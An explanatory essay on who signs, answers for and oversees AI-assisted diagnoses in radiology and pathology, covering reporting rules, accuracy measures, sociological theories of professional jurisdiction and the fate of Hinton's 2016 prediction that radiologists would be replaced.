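# Who answers for a diagnosis when AI makes it: radiology, pathology and the theory of professions

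## What does a doctor take on by signing a diagnosis?

Specialists in radiology and pathology identify disease mainly by looking. Radiologists interpret X-rays, mammograms and CT and MRI scans, and pathologists examine tissue and cells under a microscope. Eye specialists do similar work with photographs of the retina. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does parts of this reading. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device may go on sale, cleared at least 255 AI devices for radiology in 2025 alone. With most of this software, a doctor still reads the image and signs the result, but a few products issue some results without a doctor reading the image. Doctors, hospitals, software makers and regulators are still working out who must explain a wrong diagnosis, who must pay for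 the harm and who should have been watching the software. The answer also matters to sociologists, because their theories predict how a profession keeps or loses control of its work.

When a named doctor signs off on a report, they adopt it as the official diagnosis. Pathologists call this sign-out.

### From request to signed report

A chest X-ray begins when an emergency doctor who wants to know why a patient is short of breath sends the radiology department a short history and a question. UK radiation law requires this doctor, the referrer, to make the history adequate and accurate, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025). A radiographer takes the X-ray. The emergency doctor may look at it straight away and start treatment. The radiologist reads it later, sometimes days later, compares it with older X-rays,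 and dictates the findings and a conclusion.

In urgent cases a preliminary report may go out first, but the final report is the definitive record. If the two differ significantly, the radiologist should make reasonably sure that the treating doctor receives the correction, under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*. The American college also holds that only physicians may interpret images, so a technologist or nurse may not write even a draft interpretation that only a radiologist will see. The British college, by contrast, accepts reports from radiographers and sonographers who work in a narrow field within a radiologist-led team. It asks every author to give a name, job title and registration number.

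In pathology, a surgeon removes a tissue sample, and laboratory staff preserve it and prepare thin, stained slices on glass slides. A pathologist examines the slides, makes the diagnosis and signs the report. *Analytic Systems*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires a qualified person to sign every tissue report and allows only the individual who examined the tissue and made the diagnosis to authorise an electronic signature. By signing, the pathologist therefore vouches for the diagnosis and for having examined the tissue.

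The same rules are looser for cervical smears. A trained technologist may screen up to 100 slides in 24 hours, and a supervisor has to confirm and sign only those with reactive or abnormal changes. The laboratory must re-examine at least 10% of the smears the technologist judges negative before it reports them. A US laboratory can therefore already report a normal result without a second person checking the slide, with workload limits and sample audits replacing the check on each case.

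### What the signature sets in motion

The first consequence of a signed diagnosis is treatment. A surgeon will plan an operation, or an oncologist will plan chemotherapy, based on the judgment of a specialist whom the patient has probably never met.

Payment can also depend on a written report. Under the eCFR's *Conditions for payment*, Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for older people, pays for a radiologist's interpretation only if such a report goes into the patient's hospital record. An emergency doctor who looks at the same film without writing a full specialist-style report has carried out a "review", which earns no separate fee, according to the Medicare manual reproduced in Molina Healthcare's *X-Rays and EKGs Furnished to Emergency Room Patients*.

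A patient, an employer or a court can also see from the name on the report whose judgement it was. The signer has to make sure that urgent findings get through. Most reports go through the hospital's ordinary channels, but for something like a pneumothorax (air leaked between the lung and the chest wall), the American College of Radiology considers a phone call or a conversation appropriate, and accepts an electronic message if the recipient acknowledges it. The radiologist should record the contact. If the radiologist cannot reach the referrer quickly, it may be right to tell the patient directly. Findings that are serious and unexpected but not immediately dangerous, such as a possible cancer, may need the same care.

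Unexpected findings can be reported and still not be acted on. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, which investigated safety failures in England's National Health Service, describes one such case in *Failures in communication or follow-up of unexpected significant radiological findings*. A 76-year-old woman came to an emergency department with chest pain. Doctors diagnosed a heart attack, and she went home after the cardiac team put a stent in one of her arteries. The report on her chest X-ray, completed 12 days after the X-ray was taken, identified a possible lung cancer. It went to the emergency department, which had requested the X-ray but was no longer treating her. Staff sent a letter and an email to the cardiac team and copied the letter to her general practitioner. Neither letter arrived, and nobody acted on the email. Three months later, her general practitioner found the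 report while looking into her weight loss and cough. She died just over two months after the hospital admission that confirmed the cancer.

The radiologist in this case read the X-ray correctly. The radiologist also had a duty to report clearly and to flag a finding that others might overlook. The referring team had a duty to read and act on the result of every test it ordered, and the hospital had a duty to supply a system that tracks whether anyone has done so. HSIB cites a 2013 American survey in which 23% of radiologists had been involved in at least one malpractice suit over failed communication. An AI that spotted the cancer on the day of the X-ray might have shortened the 12-day wait, but a doctor would still have had to act on the result.

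### Accountability, liability and oversight

In ordinary speech all of these parties were "responsible", but the word covers at least three separate things. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision to patients, employers or professional bodies. Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. Oversight means watching an AI system's work, case by case or across many cases, with the power to correct or stop it.

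One doctor can carry accountability, liability and oversight, but these can also fall to different parties. Suppose that an English hospital uses software that marks suspicious spots on chest films. The hospital replaces its X-ray machines, the software starts to miss small nodules on the new images, and a radiologist signs a normal report for a patient with early lung cancer. The radiologist is accountable and must explain the miss to the patient and perhaps to the General Medical Council, which registers UK doctors. The hospital, as the employer, is liable for the compensation. The maker, under the contract in this example, is responsible for oversight of the software across its many cases. It compares results from every site each month and can switch the product off. The radiologist could have caught this nodule, but could hardly have told from a single film that the software had got worse.

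Vara, a Berlin company that sells AI for breast screening, does this kind of monitoring. It lists new hardware among the things that can degrade a system's performance. It tracks cancer detection and other signals at each site, and returns a site to full reading by radiologists when these signals move outside set limits.

*Who Is Responsible (and Liable) for AI Use in Healthcare?* (Dixe de Oliveira Santo and Cook, 2022) cites a survey in which 66% of the public and 57% of physicians thought the physician should be held responsible for an error involving AI. Physicians were more likely than the public to also hold the vendor (44% against 33%) and the healthcare organisation (29% against 23%) responsible.

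### Five ways AI enters the work

How much a doctor vouches for by signing a diagnosis depends on what the software did beforehand. A single chest X-ray might show both a small pneumothorax and, behind the collarbone, a faint nodule that may be cancer.

**Triage** is sorting cases by urgency or by likelihood of disease. Under the definition in the FDA's *Product Classification*, triage-and-notification software may move a film up the queue and alert a clinician, but may pass on nothing else from its analysis. AuntMinnie's *Envisionit receives FDA clearance for Radify system* reported that one such product, Radify, is cleared for pneumothorax and for fluid around the lung. If the software flags the pneumothorax, a radiologist reads the whole film sooner, including the nodule, and answers for the report in the usual way. If the software misses it, the film waits while flagged films are read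 first, and no radiologist has looked at it during that wait. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a simulation in which triage cut the average time to a report on pneumothorax from 80 to 36 minutes, though the longest waits for critical findings could grow without safeguards. The hospital seems the natural one to answer for the delay to a missed film, since the Royal College of Radiologists expects the provider to set the rules for priority and turnaround.

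**Marking** draws attention to a region without judging it. The FDA calls this computer-assisted detection, or CADe. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a DeepHealth product that detects and localises suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). On the example film, such software might draw a box around the nodule but not the pneumothorax. The radiologist has looked at the film and answers for all of it, including the part outside the box.

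**Grading** software, known as computer-assisted diagnosis or CADx, adds an assessment, such as a 70% probability that the nodule is malignant. The radiologist still views the film and signs, but now has to accept or reject a number that can't be checked by eye. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition to exempt several kinds of radiology software from its premarket review. The petition had argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made the software less safe or effective. The FDA replied, as Carey reports, that it is often unknown whether an individual patient has the disease when the software gives its output. After a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor may need a biopsy to learn whether a suspicious finding is cancer.

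**Drafting** software writes the text of the report, which the radiologist edits and signs. The draft might describe a pneumothorax and omit a nodule. The finished report can look exactly like one dictated from scratch, whether the radiologist studied the film for two minutes or skimmed the draft for ten seconds. The Royal College of Radiologists wants AI-generated content labelled, and a named human author to review, verify and approve it and to take responsibility for the final report. It adds that AI-generated formats should not "imply a degree of scrutiny that has not taken place". A hospital would have trouble enforcing this requirement of honesty from the report alone.

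Drafting is also the newest of these uses. The drafting tools come from Cognita, Aidoc, Voio and Harrison.ai, and the FDA had authorised none of them by late June 2026, according to a news article that the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) reposted. By then Aidoc's software had received a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, as Hall (2026) reported in *Aidoc’s First Read X-Ray Reporting Software Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*. Harrison.ai announced its own designation that November in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

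When software **issues a result alone**, it classifies the film as normal and sends out the result without a doctor looking at the image or signing for it. For the example film, that result would be wrong in two ways, and who would answer for it is an open question. The question already matters in practice because Vara now has European approval to report some screening mammograms as normal in this way.

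In the first four uses, the software is assistive AI, meaning a doctor reviews the case before a result goes out. In the fifth, it is autonomous AI. The vocabulary is not settled. Vara calls its product "Autonomous Triage", and the FDA's guidance on detection software also uses "computer-triage" for devices that spare a clinician from reading normal scans, which is a much bigger step than reordering a queue. The American Medical Association, which maintains the billing codes US doctors use, defines autonomy differently. In its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, the lowest of three "autonomous" levels covers software that recommends a definitive diagnosis for a doctor to accept or reject. By that definition, some report-drafting software might count as autonomous even though a radiologist signs every report.

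### Measuring how often a reader is right

Four terms describe the accuracy and workload of readers, human or machine. Suppose a screening programme examines 1,000 women, 10 of whom have breast cancer. A reader flags 8 of the 10 women with cancer and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 without it.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader identifies, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader correctly clears, here 891 out of 990, or 90%. The recall rate is the share of all those screened whom the programme calls back for further tests, here 107 out of 1,000, or 10.7%. Only 8 of those 107 women have cancer.

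There is a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. A reader who becomes more suspicious might find 9 cancers but recall 198 healthy women, which raises sensitivity to 90% and lowers specificity to 80%. A single figure for "accuracy" does not show this trade-off. Software that called every mammogram normal would be right for 990 of the 1,000 women but would find no cancers.

In a hospital study of AI-drafted reports, the software also raised alerts for unexpected pneumothorax. Across 97,651 X-ray studies, its sensitivity was 72.7% and its specificity 99.9%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*. It seldom raised a false alarm, but it missed more than a quarter of the cases it was meant to find. That may be acceptable for an extra alert when a radiologist reads every film anyway, but it would be alarming in software that worked alone.

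Double reading, in which two readers examine every mammogram, is common in European breast screening. If the first reader finds eight of ten cancers and the second finds one of the two that were missed, sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%. The second reader also adds false alarms, so a programme may send disagreements to an arbitrator before it recalls anyone. Double reading takes more labour, since a programme that screens 1,000 women needs 2,000 readings. Vara puts the share of normal mammograms at around 97%, so about 1,940 of those readings are of normal mammograms.

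## What do theories of professions predict when a machine can diagnose?

A screening manager who has many normal mammograms to read and too few radiologists has an obvious reason to give some of the work to software. Hospitals faced similar choices when nurses began to prescribe drugs and radiographers began to report X-rays. Sociologists have used cases like these to explain how a profession gains, keeps and loses jurisdiction, meaning its recognised control over a kind of work. Their theories make different testable predictions about how many specialists there will be, who will sign the diagnosis, who will be liable for a mistake and who will supervise the AI.

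### Abbott's theory of jurisdiction

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott started from the work professions do, whereas most earlier sociologists had studied how a single profession organised itself. In his account, professions compete for a limited stock of problems, so one occupation's gain is often another's loss, and new technology keeps shifting the boundaries between them.

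Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. For the faint nodule behind the collarbone in the earlier example, diagnosis means classifying the shadow as a possible cancer rather than an old scar. Inference is the reasoning a radiologist needs when the classification does not settle what to do, such as weighing the patient's smoking history against two years without growth. Treatment, for a radiologist, is usually a recommendation, such as a CT scan this week or another film in three months.

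A profession's jurisdiction depends heavily on inference, the reasoning that leads from diagnosis to treatment. If that step is automatic, outsiders can learn it or build a machine to do it. If every case needs long and obscure reasoning, the profession struggles to show that its methods work. A machine that can diagnose takes over only one part of the job, and the theory suggests that specialists will move towards inference and argue that it was always the most important part.

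Professions control their work through abstract knowledge. *Knowledge Claims, Jurisdictional Control and Professional Status*, a study of how doctors and nurses argued over prescribing, defines professions as "exclusive occupational groups applying somewhat abstract knowledge to particular cases". Abstract knowledge also lets a profession expand into new work. Physicists and engineers developed CT and MRI, but radiologists took over both by arguing that reading the images required knowledge of anatomy and disease. They could try the same with AI by treating its errors as a radiological subject, although data scientists also have abstract knowledge of those errors.

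A profession loses control of work more easily once it has written its knowledge down as rules. A 2019 review of Abbott's book, also titled *The system of professions*, gives the example of library cataloguing, once an esoteric skill, which passed down to clerical staff after librarians codified it. A profession may also give such work away on purpose. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues, 2026) cites Abbott's advice that professionals should pass "dangerously routine work" to assistants, because doing it themselves makes them look less expert.

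A profession makes its claims before the public, in law and in the workplace, and these claims can diverge. An emergency doctor who glances at a film and treats the patient has already made the diagnosis in the workplace, but the official diagnosis still comes from the radiologist. Abbott's earlier article on lawyers, *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), describes formal treaties that the American Bar Association negotiated with accountants, bankers and other occupations. These treaties had little to do with who did the work from day to day.

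Few contests end in outright victory. Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, list five limited settlements from Abbott's theory, which fall short of full jurisdiction. The full list, with a medical example of each, runs as follows:

- Full jurisdiction: one profession controls the work. US pathologists come close to this through their control over signing tissue reports.
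- Subordination: the profession directs other groups who do part of the work. Radiographers take X-rays for radiologists, who interpret them.
- Intellectual jurisdiction: the profession controls the knowledge but lets others practise. Under a patient group direction, a nurse supplies named medicines by following written instructions that doctors, pharmacists and nurses drew up together.
- Division of labour: two groups hold separate, interdependent and formally equal parts of a task. Kroezen and colleagues put supplementary prescribing here, in which a doctor diagnoses and a nurse or pharmacist then prescribes in consultation with the doctor.
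- Advisory jurisdiction: one group may interpret or partly modify what another does in its own territory. A hospital pharmacist who queries a dose, but leaves the prescription to the doctor, has this kind of influence.
- Client differentiation: groups do similar work for different people. Psychiatrists see many patients with severe mental illness, while counsellors see many with milder distress.

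Software that drafts a report for a radiologist to correct fits subordination fairly well. Software that clears low-risk mammograms on its own looks more like client differentiation, because it sorts women by their likelihood of cancer. It could also be intellectual jurisdiction, if radiologists choose the threshold below which the software may clear a mammogram. Two screening programmes could therefore use the same product on similar women but have different settlements, if radiologists set the threshold in one and the manufacturer sets it in the other.

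The nurses' case also suggests what might influence a settlement. Kroezen and colleagues reviewed 124 publications and found nurse prescribing in seven countries, under terms that ranged from independence to close supervision by doctors. Nurses seemed to get wider rights where the change was driven by a wish for efficiency. If AI follows the same pattern, a shortage of radiologists could do more to help autonomous AI gain acceptance than another improvement in accuracy. The parallel is loose because a nurse, unlike an AI system, can hold a licence and lose it.

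The 2019 review *The system of professions* found no formula for weighing the many variables in Abbott's theory against each other, and concluded that the theory could show where professions would clash but not who would win. Any forecast drawn from it is therefore an interpretation, not a strict deduction.

### Dominance and closed markets

Eliot Freidson, a sociologist of medicine, gave power more weight than competition. *The Professional Dominance Perspective Revisited* quotes his description of a profession as an occupation whose dominant position in a division of labour gives it control over the substance of its own work. *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* points out that autonomy alone does not make an occupation dominant, because many occupations have autonomy over their work but little power. Doctors also direct the work of other people. *Professional Dominance or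 Proletarianization* summarises Freidson's position as being that doctors' control extends to the production of medical knowledge and the organisation of medicine.

From this point of view, AI is one more subordinate. Doctors would write the rules for its use, sit on the committees that buy it and decide what counts as an error. They would also keep signing the reports, and would probably accept liability to stay in charge. The obvious weakness of this view is that many doctors are now employees, and a hospital that pays the radiologists and buys the software might not let them write the rules.

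Magali Sarfatti Larson focused on the market in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), which compared professions in nineteenth-century England and the United States and described a "professional project". In *Professions and organizations*, Muzio and Kirkpatrick (2011) explain this as a systematic attempt to turn scarce knowledge and skill into secure social and financial rewards. The usual method is closure, which means controlling who may enter the occupation and compete for its work. Looking back, Larson (2018) stressed that reformers and practitioners, rather than "society" in general, carried out these projects. They linked long formal education to well-rewarded jobs.

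By this argument, cheap machine reading threatens the scarcity that radiologists' incomes depend on. Theory therefore predicts that their organisations will defend rules that reserve interpretation, signature and payment for licensed specialists. The AI campaigns of medical associations are a natural place to look for evidence of this. The number of radiologists would then depend more on training places and payment rules than on the accuracy of the software. Restricting who can sign also creates a liability problem for the profession, because the people who sign are the easiest to sue. One would expect radiologists to ask software makers to share the cost of errors while keeping the sole right to sign.

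### Dismantling the job, or dividing it into tasks

Richard and Daniel Susskind, a father and son who write about technology and professional work, expect the closed market to break down. *The Future of the Professions* (2018) describes a "grand bargain" in which citizens and the state gave professions the right, often an exclusive one, to provide certain services. In return, the professions acted as gatekeepers of practical expertise. The Susskinds think this arrangement suited a society that stored knowledge in print and in experts' heads, but no longer suits one that relies on the internet.

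They expect technology to make professionals more efficient at first. In the long run, they expect machines, or less highly trained people using machines, to do most of what professionals do now. They answer the objection that a machine lacks judgement by arguing that it can match an expert's results without copying the expert's reasoning. A program that finds more cancers than a radiologist would be useful however it found them.

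The Susskinds' forecast is hard to test because it concerns the long run and has no date. Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, predicted in 2016 that software would outdo radiologists within about five years. A growing number of radiologists in 2026 would count against a quick version of the Susskinds' theory, but not against a slow one.

Economists usually divide the job up before asking what will happen to it. They treat it as a bundle of tasks, some of which software can take over and some of which it can help with. Aristidou (2026), in *Reconfiguring work*, notes that O*NET, a US database of occupations, lists 30 tasks for radiologists. The effect on employment then depends on simple arithmetic:

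radiologists needed = scans per year × radiologist hours per scan ÷ hours each radiologist works per year

Suppose a hospital does 100,000 scans a year, each scan takes 15 minutes of a radiologist's time, and each radiologist works 1,600 hours a year. The hospital needs about 15.6 radiologists. If looking at the images takes up 40% of that time and AI halves it, the time per scan falls to 12 minutes and the hospital needs only 12.5. But faster reading may lead doctors to order more scans. If the number of scans rises by 25%, the hospital needs 15.6 radiologists again. If checking the AI's output then adds a minute and a half per scan, it needs 17.6, which is more than it needed without AI.

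So the task-based view can predict fewer radiologists or more, depending on demand. Aristidou's deeper objection is that the tasks are not so easy to separate. Automating one can disrupt the next or create new supervisory work, and solid empirical studies have not yet confirmed the expected savings in radiology.

### Expertise as a network

Gil Eyal, a sociologist at Columbia University, distinguishes expertise from experts. In a 2013 article, *For a Sociology of Expertise*, Eyal argued that expertise is a network of people, devices, concepts and places that together get a task done. Eyal traced the rise in autism diagnoses in the United States to the closing of large institutions for people with intellectual disabilities. After the closings, parents, therapists and researchers built a new way of identifying and treating children that no single profession controlled.

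On this view, the ability to find a lung nodule belongs to a network that includes the scanner, the old films on which engineers trained the software, the radiologist and the clinic that follows up the result. This ability could spread to general practitioners or nurses without radiologists disappearing. The theory is hard to refute in general, because almost any arrangement is a network of some kind. But it does imply that a change anywhere in the network can make the diagnosis fail, even if the software stays the same. An example would be the hospital described earlier, whose new X-ray machines caused the software to miss nodules.

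### One scanner in two hospitals

In a 1986 study, Stephen Barley, who studies work and technology, compared how radiology departments at two Massachusetts hospitals adjusted to an earlier machine, the CT scanner. Barley observed both departments before their identical scanners came into use and for nearly nine months afterwards, and recorded how doctors and technologists dealt with each other. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) describes the study in detail.

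The hospital that Barley called Suburban hired a radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT. Within three weeks they had begun to solve problems together. In the fourth week, five radiologists without CT experience began to rotate through the unit. The technologists knew more about the scanner than these radiologists did, and taught them discreetly. When some radiologists asked about pathology, technologists offered interpretations of the scans. The radiologists became anxious and hostile, and blamed technologists for faults in the equipment. Eventually the radiologists retreated to their office, and the technologists made many routine scanning decisions themselves.

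At the other hospital, Urban, it was the radiologists who knew more about CT. One had experience with it and another had kept up with the research, while the eight technologists came from other kinds of imaging. The radiologists gave orders without reasons, contradicted themselves and took over the controls. The technologists could see no method in this and kept asking for directions, which the radiologists took as a sign that the technologists were not trying to learn. Technologists gained some discretion only after the hospital moved four of them out and brought in less experienced radiologists, and even then radiologists stayed to guide the scanning.

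The scanner did not determine who would make the decisions. Barley thought that how expertise was divided between doctors and technologists might explain the difference between the hospitals. Black and colleagues later built a simulation in which the benefits came soonest when the two groups had similar amounts of expertise in running the machine, but they based it on Barley's observations, so it is not independent confirmation. Barley also studied only two hospitals. For AI, it matters that technologists at Suburban gained control only over how to produce the scans, while doctors continued to make the diagnoses.

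### What each theory predicts

None of these theories includes a rule for compensating patients harmed by AI. The liability entries in the table below are inferences from each theory's account of control, and they are less certain than the other entries.

| Theory | Number of specialists | Who signs | Who is liable | Who supervises the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction (Abbott) | Holds up if specialists move to harder cases and AI oversight; falls if rivals take that work too | Specialists for difficult cases, perhaps others for routine ones | The specialist where AI is subordinate; the maker or hospital takes more where it works separately | Whichever group persuades others that it understands AI errors |
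| Professional dominance (Freidson) | Steady or rising | A doctor | Mainly the doctor, as the price of control | Doctors, under rules they write |
| Market closure (Larson) | Depends on training places and payment rules | Licensed specialists, even where their review adds little | Specialists, who press makers to share the cost | Specialists, perhaps with a new qualification |
| Dismantling (the Susskinds) | Falls in the long run | Eventually nobody for routine cases | Whoever provides the system | Makers and new technical occupations |
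| Networks (Eyal) | No fixed direction, but more non-specialists can diagnose | Varies with the network | Several parties share it | A mixed team of doctors, engineers and makers |
| Local negotiation (Barley) | No general prediction | A doctor, though others may shape the decision | The law decides, but staff blame each other differently in each hospital | Varies between hospitals with the same software |
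| Bundles of tasks (economists) | Rises if scan numbers grow faster than time per scan falls | A doctor, for as long as the law requires it | No direct prediction; liability is a cost that can slow automation | Whoever can do this new task most cheaply |

Autonomous AI is a better test of these theories than a radiologist's signature on most reports, which nearly all of them allow for in the short run. If hospitals adopted it widely against doctors' wishes, that would count strongly against Freidson's theory. If radiologists gladly gave up reading normal mammograms, that would be harder to explain as market closure than as a profession shedding routine work. If similar hospitals with the same product put different people in charge of supervising it, that would support Barley's theory.

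### Can software be a rival?

A basic objection to applying Abbott's theory here is that his competitors are occupations, whose members train, organise and ask legislatures for rights. Software cannot join a college or apply for a licence. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?*, which applies Abbott's theory to another field, lists expert systems with databases and classifications as tools that professionals use. By that reasoning, AI is a tool for radiologists, as the microscope is for pathologists, rather than a competitor.

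The usual reply is that the rivals are those who stand to gain from the software, including its makers, hospital managers and other doctors who could use it without asking a radiologist. Abbott's work on lawyers supports this. *Jurisdictional Conflicts* examines complaints about unqualified legal practice in England from 1870 to 1940 and in two American states from 1910 to 1950. American lawyers competed mainly with corporations and British lawyers with the state, neither of which is a profession. Similarly, Vara, a company, sought European approval to take over part of radiologists' work by reporting some mammograms as normal.

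A profession can also lose work without a visible fight. In 1892 the president of the Law Society, which represents English solicitors, noted that merchants in the City of London had largely abandoned the High Court. Tired of the delay and expense, they took their disputes to private arbitrators. A general practitioner would be doing much the same if an instant AI reading meant they never sent the film to a radiologist.

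Recent studies of hospital staff support the reply's point about managers. Baeza and colleagues describe research by Scarbrough and colleagues in which radiologists saw AI as an "antagonistic agent" that challenged their jurisdiction, while managers hoped for faster throughput. One would expect this split if managers were the rivals, but it is only a difference of opinion. Radiologists' opinions also vary. *Professionals' responses to the introduction of AI innovations in radiology*, a study conducted before adoption, found people who were open to new technology and hoped it would ease staff shortages, but who distrusted inflated claims and worried about changes to their skills.

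The radiotherapy study is a harder test because its subjects had all used the AI software for at least a year. Baeza and colleagues interviewed 32 oncologists, radiographers, dosimetrists and clinical scientists at five English cancer centres. The software outlines healthy organs on CT scans so that staff can keep radiation away from them. One clinical scientist said outlining used to take between half an hour and two hours per patient, and the software took five or ten minutes. An oncologist estimated that about three-quarters of the outlines needed no change and about 2% needed redoing from scratch. The software made some strange mistakes, such as swapping left and right when patients lay face down.

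Staff in the study disliked outlining by hand, but nobody wanted to lose the task. The oncologist still signed off the result, and Baeza and colleagues found no contest over jurisdiction. They call this a "partial discard", in which the software does the tedious first draft and the professionals then check it.

The calm over outlining is not a safe guide to diagnosis. An oncologist can see whether a line follows the edge of the bladder, but a radiologist has no such check on a probability of cancer. Baeza and colleagues cite work by Lebovitz and colleagues at a US hospital, where AI diagnoses often conflicted with those of radiologists, who also drew on the patient's history and other tests. All 32 people in the study did or oversaw the outlining, so it could not record claims by managers or the software's makers. One clinical scientist said that without the software, the centre would have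 had to hire more staff to keep up with its growing number of patients, so managers there may have got what they wanted without anyone noticing a contest.

Aristidou reads the evidence on outlining differently, citing studies that followed hospitals over time to argue that giving even this narrow task to AI can change accountability and professional boundaries. Both accounts can be true if staff can welcome a tool that is also rearranging their work. Aristidou expects some of radiologists' work to pass to radiographers, technologists and other doctors, although radiologists' legal responsibility for reports limits how far this can go. The claim that other doctors will become rivals still rests mostly on argument. The radiotherapy interviews could hardly have tested it, since general practitioners have little use for an outline of the bladder made for planning radiation.

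## Why did AI not replace radiologists by 2026?

The best-known forecast about radiology came from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people "should stop training radiologists now" because AI would do better than radiologists within five years. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off the cliff but hasn't yet looked down. He hedged slightly, saying "It might be 10 years," according to the fuller quotation a radiology resident gave in The New Republic in 2024.

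The economist Joshua Gans was there and recalls no objection from the two other AI researchers on stage. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over image-based diagnosis from the advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton's comparison of radiologists to the coyote implies a further claim, that their jobs would disappear. One of these claims could be true and another false. AI could read scans better than any radiologist while hospitals went on hiring, and even a shrinking profession has to train some people to replace those who retire.

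Hinton has revised the forecast several times. In 2023 he gave AI another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, according to the essay in The New Republic. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reported that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and that he now expected AI and a radiologist to interpret most images together. By June 2026 he expected radiologists to have a smaller role. In an interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he admitted to being "way early" but said that AI would "in the end" read nearly all scans, with radiologists perhaps helping on a few tricky ones.

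### Can AI read images better than a radiologist?

Most radiology software looks for one finding in one type of image, such as nodules on a chest CT, a point Gans takes from Deena Mousa's article in *Works in Progress*. Mousa wrote that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models, and put the right question to each, to cover even a modest part of a day's work. On some narrow tasks, AI tools interpret images as well as trained radiologists and occasionally better, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. The next section describes the screening trials that test this.

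The general-purpose models of 2026 do not have this limitation, since a user can show them any image and ask an open question, but their results on difficult images are still uneven. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave 32 real patient cases to seven leading systems, had experts grade all 224 answers, and found that the models "stop reading an image at the first finding". A model that did this with the chest film from the first section would report the pneumothorax and miss the nodule. The researchers chose cases with features known to mislead pattern-matching, so the models would presumably do better on an ordinary day's films. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), models had a mean accuracy score of 0.646 in radiology, the lowest of eight specialties, compared with 0.949 in neurology.

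Neither result shows how radiologists would have done on the same cases. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) does compare AI systems with three board-certified radiologists. On 80 chest X-rays that all contained the finding in question, the radiologists identified it in 81%, 74% and 59% of cases. They also agreed with each other only weakly, scoring 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers chose this hard set by looking at the answers of four AI systems, and it had no normal X-rays, so it could not measure false alarms. Still, a system that found 70% would have done better than one of these radiologists and worse than the other two, so whether AI is "better than radiologists" depends a good deal on which radiologists it is compared with.

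If a model can answer questions about a chest X-ray without using the image, a high score does not prove that it can read X-rays.

So Hinton's first claim was wrong by his own deadline if it meant everything a radiologist reads, though it was right about some of that work.

### What happened to the jobs

The number of radiologists in the US has grown, though estimates of the growth differ. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reported that a Yale group counted 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, an increase of 12%. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, a research body of the American College of Radiology, found an increase of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, that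 the number had grown by about 10% over the past ten years. Most of this growth only kept up with the population. In the Yale figures, radiologists per 100,000 people rose from 11.1 to 11.5.

Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up about 9% in a year, according to a Medscape survey of only about 177 radiologists, reported in Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. The doctors' network Doximity reported a smaller rise of 6.6%, according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a much lower mean of $353,960 for 31,960 radiologists in May 2023, but its survey excludes the self-employed, and many radiologists are partners in their own practices.

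Employers have trouble filling posts. The recruiting platform RadBoard counted 7,469 open radiology job postings in May 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. That number equals about a fifth of the whole profession, so the count may include some jobs more than once. The 1,470 postings open for more than 60 days are probably a better sign of shortage. Patients are also waiting longer. A Neiman Institute study of Medicare claims, reported by Imaging Technology News (2026), found that the time between an outpatient scan and its interpretation rose 27% in 2024 and 177% over the ten years to 2024.

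The American College of Radiology has an interest in showing a shortage, and Larson's theory of market closure predicts that it would publicise one. But pay surveys and job boards, which the college does not own, also indicate a shortage. Hinton's second claim has so far been wrong by a wide margin.

### What if training had stopped?

Hospitals expanded radiology training, the opposite of what Hinton advised. The Yale group found that US radiology residency places rose from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that programmes offered 1,478 places in March 2026, 5% more than the year before. They filled all but about 35, based on figures in AuntMinnie (2026).

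If US programmes had stopped recruiting radiologists in 2016, as advised, the first missing group would have finished training in about 2021, because radiologists spend a year in general medicine and four years in residency after medical school. By 2026 at least five groups of roughly 1,100 people would have been missing, or about 5,500 radiologists. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* counted 37,482 radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients in 2023. The country would therefore have lost about one in seven radiologists while the number of scans was rising.

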